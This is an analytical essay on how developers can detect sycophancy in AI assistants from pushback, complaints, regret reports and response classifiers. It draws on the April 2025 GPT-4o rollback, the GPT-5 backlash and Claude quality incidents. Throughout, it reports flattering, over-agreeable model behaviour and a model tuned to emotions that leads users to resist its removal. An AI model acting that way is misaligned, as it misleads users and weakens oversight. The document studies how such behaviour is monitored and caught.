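### Using pushback to find flattery

Pushback is common enough that false alarms from an inaccurate classifier matter less, but pushback itself is only loosely connected to flattery. In rounded figures from Anthropic, users push back in 15% of guidance conversations, and Claude is sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. For 10,000 guidance conversations, these rates give the following counts.

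| | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 270 | 1,230 | 1,500 |
| No pushback | 765 | 7,735 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,035 | 8,965 | 10,000 |

If a developer flagged every conversation with pushback, they would catch 270 of the 1,035 sycophantic conversations (26% recall), and 82% of the flags would be false alarms (18% precision). Flagging the same number of conversations (1,500) at random would catch about 155 sycophantic ones, so flagging by pushback catches only about 115 more.

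These results are illustrative because Anthropic's published rates do not combine exactly. If the 15%, 18% and overall 9% figures are all correct, recall is 30% instead of 26%. Either way, the signal would miss most of the flattery.

Applying the correction formula to pushback gives unreliable results. The formula divides by the difference between recall (26.1%) and the false-alarm rate (13.7%), which is only 12.4 points, so each extra point of pushback adds about eight points to the estimated sycophancy rate. If pushback rose from 15% to 16% because people were more argumentative that month, the estimate would jump from 10% to 18%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when a detector is this weak.

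The estimate can be far off, as Anthropic's figures for relationship conversations show. Users pushed back in 21% of them, which would give a sycophancy rate of 59% under the formula, but Anthropic's classifier found 25%. People arguing about their partners push back more for reasons unrelated to flattery, and the formula counts all the extra pushback as a result of flattery.

### Why a rate can move when flattery has not

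A change in the mix of topics can raise the overall sycophancy rate even if Claude answers every kind of question as before. Relationships make up 12% of Claude's guidance conversations, and 25% of those are sycophantic. The overall rate is 9%, so the rate across all other topics must be about 6.8%. If relationships grew to 18% of conversations, perhaps around Valentine's Day, the overall rate would rise to 10.1%. The developer can avoid this false alarm by calculating the new overall rate with the old topic shares. Dobi and colleagues report that changes in topic mix and inconsistent labelling often cause more day-to-day movement in Pinterest's figures than sampling error does.

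The complaint rate can fall when the mix of users changes, even if the answers stay the same. Suppose subscribers complain of flattery in eight of every 10,000 conversations and free users in two, perhaps because subscribers use the assistant more and recognise its habits. If each group accounts for half of all conversations, the overall rate is five per 10,000. If free use then grows until subscribers account for only a quarter, the rate falls by 30%, to 3.5.

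If a developer moves the thumbs-down from a hidden menu to a place under every reply, twice as many annoyed users may press it. Thumbs-ups would probably rise too, which would suggest that the move caused the increase. If the developer adds "too agreeable" to the list of reasons, some complaints that users would have filed under "tone" will appear in the new category instead. Developers could measure how much of the rise the new form causes by first showing it to a random half of users.

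Rafe and Das make the general point about their police reports that nobody can tell a change in the rate from a change in reporting practice without a model of what gets written down.

Many readers presumably learned the word "sycophancy" from newspaper coverage of the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. People who had been calling the assistant "annoying" could then use the new word, so a search for it would find more complaints about the same behaviour. The coverage might also prompt people to look for flattery they had previously overlooked, in which case even a good language model used to count complaints would find more of them. One way to check is to see whether complaints also rose about a model that had not changed.

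A model can also keep its reputation for flattery after it has become less flattering. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users consider ChatGPT's flattery as bad as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests cannot settle the matter, since the users may have asked about subjects that the reporter did not try. A search for "sycophancy" would also miss complaints that use only the word "glaze", which is slang for "flatter".

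### The GPT-5 backlash

Complaints about ChatGPT rose sharply in August 2025, just after its answers had become less flattering. On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default model and removed GPT‑4o for most users. OpenAI's early tests had found about 70% less sycophancy in GPT‑5's main chat model than in GPT‑4o. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought that GPT‑5's sycophancy "still isn't great" but agreed that it had changed.

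Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the r/ChatGPT forum almost as soon as GPT‑5 launched. One post with 10,000 upvotes said that GPT‑4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Three days after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT‑4o would return. A developer who used the number of complaints to measure flattery would have concluded that GPT‑5 was much more flattering than GPT‑4o.

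On the forum LessWrong, Newgas summed up the episode as OpenAI reducing sycophancy and getting "a ton of complaints" asking for the old model back. But in the same comment, Newgas blames much of the trouble on a botched launch that left users with lower limits and weaker models. Other reported complaints weren't requests for flattery either. Platformer describes users whose work routines had broken and others who suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by a user who wanted critiques of their fiction and said GPT‑5 had pretended to have read a story.

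*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o in the nine days from 6 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT‑4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai also found that losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so they show why some people were upset but not how many were.

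*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger collection of posts. Of the posts the researchers could classify, about 15.3% discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, and 14.9% discussed people's experiences with GPT‑4o.

Even the users who missed GPT‑4o's manner may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, reports that users called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but disputes that a loss of empathy explains the difference. If that is right, users noticed a real change but misidentified it. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. In that case, some of the loudest complaints would come from the people the old model had influenced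 most.

Sorting complaints by content would have helped, because "cold" and "too agreeable" describe opposite problems. OpenAI could also have let a random half of users keep GPT‑4o as an option. Complaints from that half would have been about GPT‑5 itself, and the extra complaints from the other half would have measured anger at losing the old model. Nobody appears to have published how many users complained of over-agreement before and after the switch, so it is unclear whether those complaints fell.

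### When several weak signals agree

Combining signals helps if they make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a developer has three signals that fire independently of one another, and each performs as well as pushback in the earlier table, flagging 26.1% of sycophantic conversations and 13.7% of the others.

| Rule for flagging a conversation | Sycophantic conversations found, of 1,035 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
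| One particular signal fires | 270 | 18% |
| At least one of the three fires | 617 | 16% |
| All three fire | 18 | 44% |

Requiring the signals to agree more than doubles the precision, to 44%, but finds only 18 cases. Accepting any signal finds 60% of the cases but also flags about 3,200 conversations without sycophancy. Neither rule combines the three weak signals into a strong one, but requiring agreement could help choose which conversations people should read.

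Errors in these signals are seldom independent, however. When the assistant tells Marcus his correct tax bill, the honest answer annoys him, so he objects, presses thumbs-down and perhaps leaves to ask another assistant. If the three signals always occurred together like this, their agreement would add no information and the precision would stay at 18%. Similarly, complaints on Reddit and X agreed in August 2025 because OpenAI had taken a model away from users of both sites.

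The signals also miss some of the same cases. If Dana is pleased with the assistant's congratulations, she will not object, press thumbs-down or complain, so the absence of all three reactions is no more reassuring than the absence of one.

Shared misses also make capture–recapture unreliable, a method ecologists use to count animals that can also estimate how many flattering conversations nobody found. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 flattering conversations found through user reactions and 300 found by a response classifier, with 30 on both lists. The classifier found half of the 60, so if it finds half of all flattering conversations, there must be $60 \times 300 / 30 = 600$ in total. According to a review cited by Rafe and Das, the two assumptions that most often fail are that the lists are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch.

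Flattery probably violates both assumptions, because users and classifiers can each spot gushing praise easily but have trouble noticing a missing caveat. If there were 900 flattering conversations, independent lists would share about 20. If the gushing cases raised the overlap to 30, the developer would estimate 600 conversations, which is a third too low.

It is still better to combine user reactions with a response classifier than with another user reaction, because a classifier does not depend on the user noticing anything. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that go to rule-breaking content is only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure reveals things that reports miss. A weak correlation can also mean that one measure is poor, but Pinterest regularly compares its labels with human judgements.

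Combining the two detectors helps less if the same model reads both the user's message and the assistant's reply. The model might take a sarcastic "thank you, oh wise one" for sincere gratitude and therefore also judge that the advice was welcome and sound. To learn how far to trust the detectors' agreement, a developer can have people label a sample of conversations and check whether both detectors fail on the same ones.

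## How quickly do these signals expose a bad update?

OpenAI began releasing its over-agreeable GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025, concluded by Sunday that it was a mistake, and finished removing it on Tuesday. User reactions will rarely expose a bad update much faster, because this one's flattery was blatant and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. But users had already complained for weeks about milder flattery in the previous version, and OpenAI went back to that version.

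### The April 2025 update, day by day

The update combined several changes, including the reward signal built from thumbs ratings and attempts to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It is unclear how new the thumbs data was. OpenAI calls it an additional signal in that account, but in its first account, a few days earlier, it described thumbs ratings as something it generally uses to shape its models.

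OpenAI then tried a handful of candidate versions on small groups of users. A version that staff called HH did best, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline tests also looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

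Staff who chat with each new version to judge its behaviour were less happy, but the two accounts differ on what these staff said. OpenAI says some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a channel on the company's internal chat system to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, some staff had identified the problem before the release, and the company overruled them because the test users were happy.

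Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces the 18 April post. Crouse's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (2025) describes the complaints that came before the update, and The Decoder (2025) gives the order of the rollback.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March | OpenAI releases an earlier update to GPT‑4o |
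| 18 April | A user posts that ChatGPT is "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" |
| 22 April | The news site eWeek reports that users find the March update too eager to please |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the new update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and complaints start at once |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
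| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back, and paying users get it later in the day |

### What ratings, complaints and staff contributed

Ratings failed in both training and testing before the release. Training on thumbs data probably made the model more flattering, and the updated model then did well in an A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI has not said whether thumbs-downs rose after the release. If most people reacted like the test users, the ratings could have improved that weekend even as many others complained.

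Public complaints probably did the most to expose the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it right away. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), Altman identified the problem on the Friday.

OpenAI is vague about what convinced it that the update was bad. It says it spent two days monitoring early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", but not whether that feedback meant ratings, written reasons or posts on social media. It also doesn't give the number of complaints, or the size and length of the A/B test.

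A small test can easily miss complaints that are obvious after a full release. Suppose that one user in 100,000 complains in public. Among 500 million weekly users, that would produce 5,000 complaints, enough to attract journalists. A test on 100,000 users would produce one, and its readers couldn't tell that the writer had a different version from most users. The same test would measure the average rating quite precisely, so the developer would have good data on how much people liked the answers but almost none on why a few hated them.

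### The five parts of the delay

A bad update stays in place until a user notices the fault and reports it, enough reports accumulate, someone interprets them correctly, and a fix ships. Nearly all of these steps take longer in Dana's case than they did in April 2025.

| Part of the delay | The GPT‑4o update | Dana's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices | Within hours, because the praise was absurd | About six weeks, when she cannot pay the rent |
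| The user reports it | The same day, in public | Perhaps never, or in a new chat |
| Reports accumulate | By the weekend | Depends on how many people use the assistant |
| Someone interprets them | By Sunday | Someone must first connect her message to the old advice |
| A fix ships | A new prompt on Sunday night, the old model by Tuesday | Helps later users but not her |

The parts can overlap, and a delay in one can outweigh speed in the rest. eWeek had reported complaints about the previous version two days before OpenAI released HH, but OpenAI lacked someone with the authority to act on them. The fix was comparatively easy because the company still had the old model. It wrote a new system prompt in hours and took about 24 hours over the full rollback to avoid causing new faults.

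### How many regret reports are enough?

A developer can calculate the accumulation step in advance. Suppose that an update raises regret reports by a fifth, from the 0.018% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues found to 0.0216%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, a developer comparing the old and new versions needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.000396}{(0.000036)^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ million}$$

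conversations in each group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new rates. In that many conversations, the old version would produce about 432 regret reports and the new one about 518. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 31, so a gap of 86 is hard to explain away. With a tenth of the conversations, the expected counts would be 43 and 52, which could easily come out the other way round.

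How long this takes depends on traffic. In the table below, the test group gets 100,000 conversations a day. The last column is for the case where everyone gets the new version and the developer has already labelled enough conversations from the old one.

| Rise in regret reports | Conversations needed per group | Test group, 100,000 a day | Whole service, 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 million | 91 days | 2.2 hours |
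| 20% | 2.4 million | 24 days | 35 minutes |
| 100% | 131,000 | 1.3 days | 2 minutes |
| 20%, with an imperfect detector | 17.6 million | 176 days | 4.2 hours |

The detector in the last row, like the one in the earlier example, catches 90% of regret reports and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. Its false alarms make the extra reports harder to detect, so the wait is about seven times as long. Halving the rise in regret reports makes the wait about four times as long.

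Labelling is also affordable for a large service. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $1,200 per million conversations with a cheap filter, labelling 2.4 million would cost about $2,900. A small company, or a large one testing cautiously on few users, can't solve the problem as easily by spending more, because it doesn't yet have enough conversations to label. A small test group limits the number of people an update can harm, but it may take so long to show the harm that the developer releases the update first.

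A response classifier needs far less data because flattering replies are much more common than regret. If Anthropic's 9% sycophancy rate for guidance conversations rose by a fifth, to 10.8%, the developer would need about 4,300 guidance conversations per group to detect the change. About 6% of conversations seek guidance, so each group would need roughly 72,000 conversations of all kinds. The test group would produce that many in about 17 hours, compared with 24 days for detecting a rise in regret.

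### Waiting for a plan to fail

More traffic produces enough reports sooner, but users can't report a bad outcome before it happens. If a user resigns on flattering advice the morning after an update, that day's conversations won't show her regret. The same is true for users who act on such advice about a loan or a marriage.

Some users feel regret quickly, such as those who regretted a message Claude had drafted as soon as they sent it to a partner. But suppose an update will eventually double regret reports, and only a tenth of the extra reports come in the first few days. The developer would see a 10% rise at first. With 100 million conversations a day, the developer could detect that rise in a couple of hours, but might decide it was too small to justify a rollback, even though the eventual rise would be ten times as large.

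Late reports can also be counted against the wrong model. If Dana had asked ChatGPT for advice on 26 April and reported her regret six weeks later, her report would have come on 7 June, more than five weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update. A developer who counted regret by the date of the report would blame whichever version was running in June. Counting by the date of the advice solves this if Dana reopens the old chat or the developer can still link her report to it. For an update that lasted five days, most regret about major decisions would come too late to help detect it, though it could still show how much harm the update had done.

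### Why gradual drift is harder to see

Gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones because users have no clear before and after to compare, and staff have no release date to investigate. If regret reports rose by 2% a week, they would double in 35 weeks, but a developer comparing each week with the one before would need about 220 million conversations a week to detect the rise. Comparing each week with the first would require far fewer. After nine or ten weeks, the total rise would be about 20%, and 2.4 million conversations would be enough to detect it. However, users and their questions may also have changed over that longer period.

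A/B tests can miss a gradual rise in flattery because they usually compare a new version with its immediate predecessor. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If five updates each made flattery 15% more common, it would roughly double, yet each update could pass its own test. The developer can guard against this by keeping a small group of users on an old version, or by running every version on the same questions.

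ChatGPT seems to have become more flattering even before the April update. After that update, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, likewise blames a series of updates. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable*, says that Altman's post followed weeks of complaints. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but the company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If so, the milder flattery had been in ChatGPT for a month when OpenAI acknowledged it, and it remained after the rollback.

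The earliest warning Hill and Valentino-DeVries described came from delighted users. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for problems such as fraud but not for signs of psychological distress. A system that counted only complaints would have missed these emails or treated them as praise.

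The rise in potentially harmful conversations that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's 2025 feedback data was also gradual, and they could see it only because Anthropic had kept rated conversations for over a year. Drift can also span generations of models. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Anthropic reports the opposite trend for its own models, so this drift may not affect every developer's models.

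### Other incidents with known dates

Few other flattery incidents have published timelines, but Anthropic has documented several episodes in which Claude's answers got worse for other reasons. These episodes show how long it takes to act on user reports of real faults that users can see.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT‑4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
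| Corrupted output from Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code set to think less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code forgetting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code told to keep its text short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The corrupted output was one of three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), another sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately degrading Claude to save money, which the company denied in a notice quoted by Willison (2025). Those users were right that the answers had got worse, but their explanation would have misled a developer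 looking for the cause. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September, 18 days after the corrupted output began.

According to Anthropic's post-mortem, the company's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, since engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Despite its low precision, a thumbs-down is therefore useful because it gives staff permission to read the conversation and see what went wrong.

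In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic was slow to interpret user reports. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users began reporting that the tool felt less intelligent soon after it started thinking less by default. Anthropic had made the change to stop long waits, and at first responded by making the setting easier to find. Most users kept the default, and the company reversed its decision only after hearing from more customers. Anthropic also found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback at first. While it was investigating, the second and third faults began, each affecting a different set of users.

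The shortest of the three Claude Code incidents probably ended quickly because Anthropic was already investigating. Staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests than before and found that the instruction to be brief was linked to a 3% drop in one of them. Several weeks of testing before the release had not revealed a problem. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the faults.

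Programmers can see their code fail, and these reports still took between four days and five weeks to lead to a fix. A fix would presumably take longer if an update subtly removed caveats from career advice. The table also leaves out bad updates that nobody noticed, since those have no end date, so the typical delay is longer than these cases suggest.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a fuller account in May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a release, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

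The large drop in sycophancy that OpenAI measured in GPT‑5 is evidence that the first group of promises had some effect. On 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford also judged GPT‑5 safer than GPT‑4o, but found it unable to detect harmful patterns that build over a long conversation. These improvements came from judging the replies, so they don't show that OpenAI has become better at reading user reactions.

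In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language model training, applies a remark by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos to the episode: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." The anecdotes were right about the April update but probably not about the GPT‑5 backlash, when the loudest complaints followed a drop in flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, having already brought back GPT‑4o, announced in October a ChatGPT that could behave more like it. Evidently, users can change a developer's plans by complaining that they miss a model as well as by complaining that they dislike one.

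OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it defines long-term satisfaction, how much weight the measure gets in training, or whether using it has reduced flattery. If the company means how often people return, the promise offers little protection, because HH's test users returned more often. Follow-up surveys would be closer to what the term suggests, but much slower.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to care about return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. A version like HH would have helped OpenAI reach that target.
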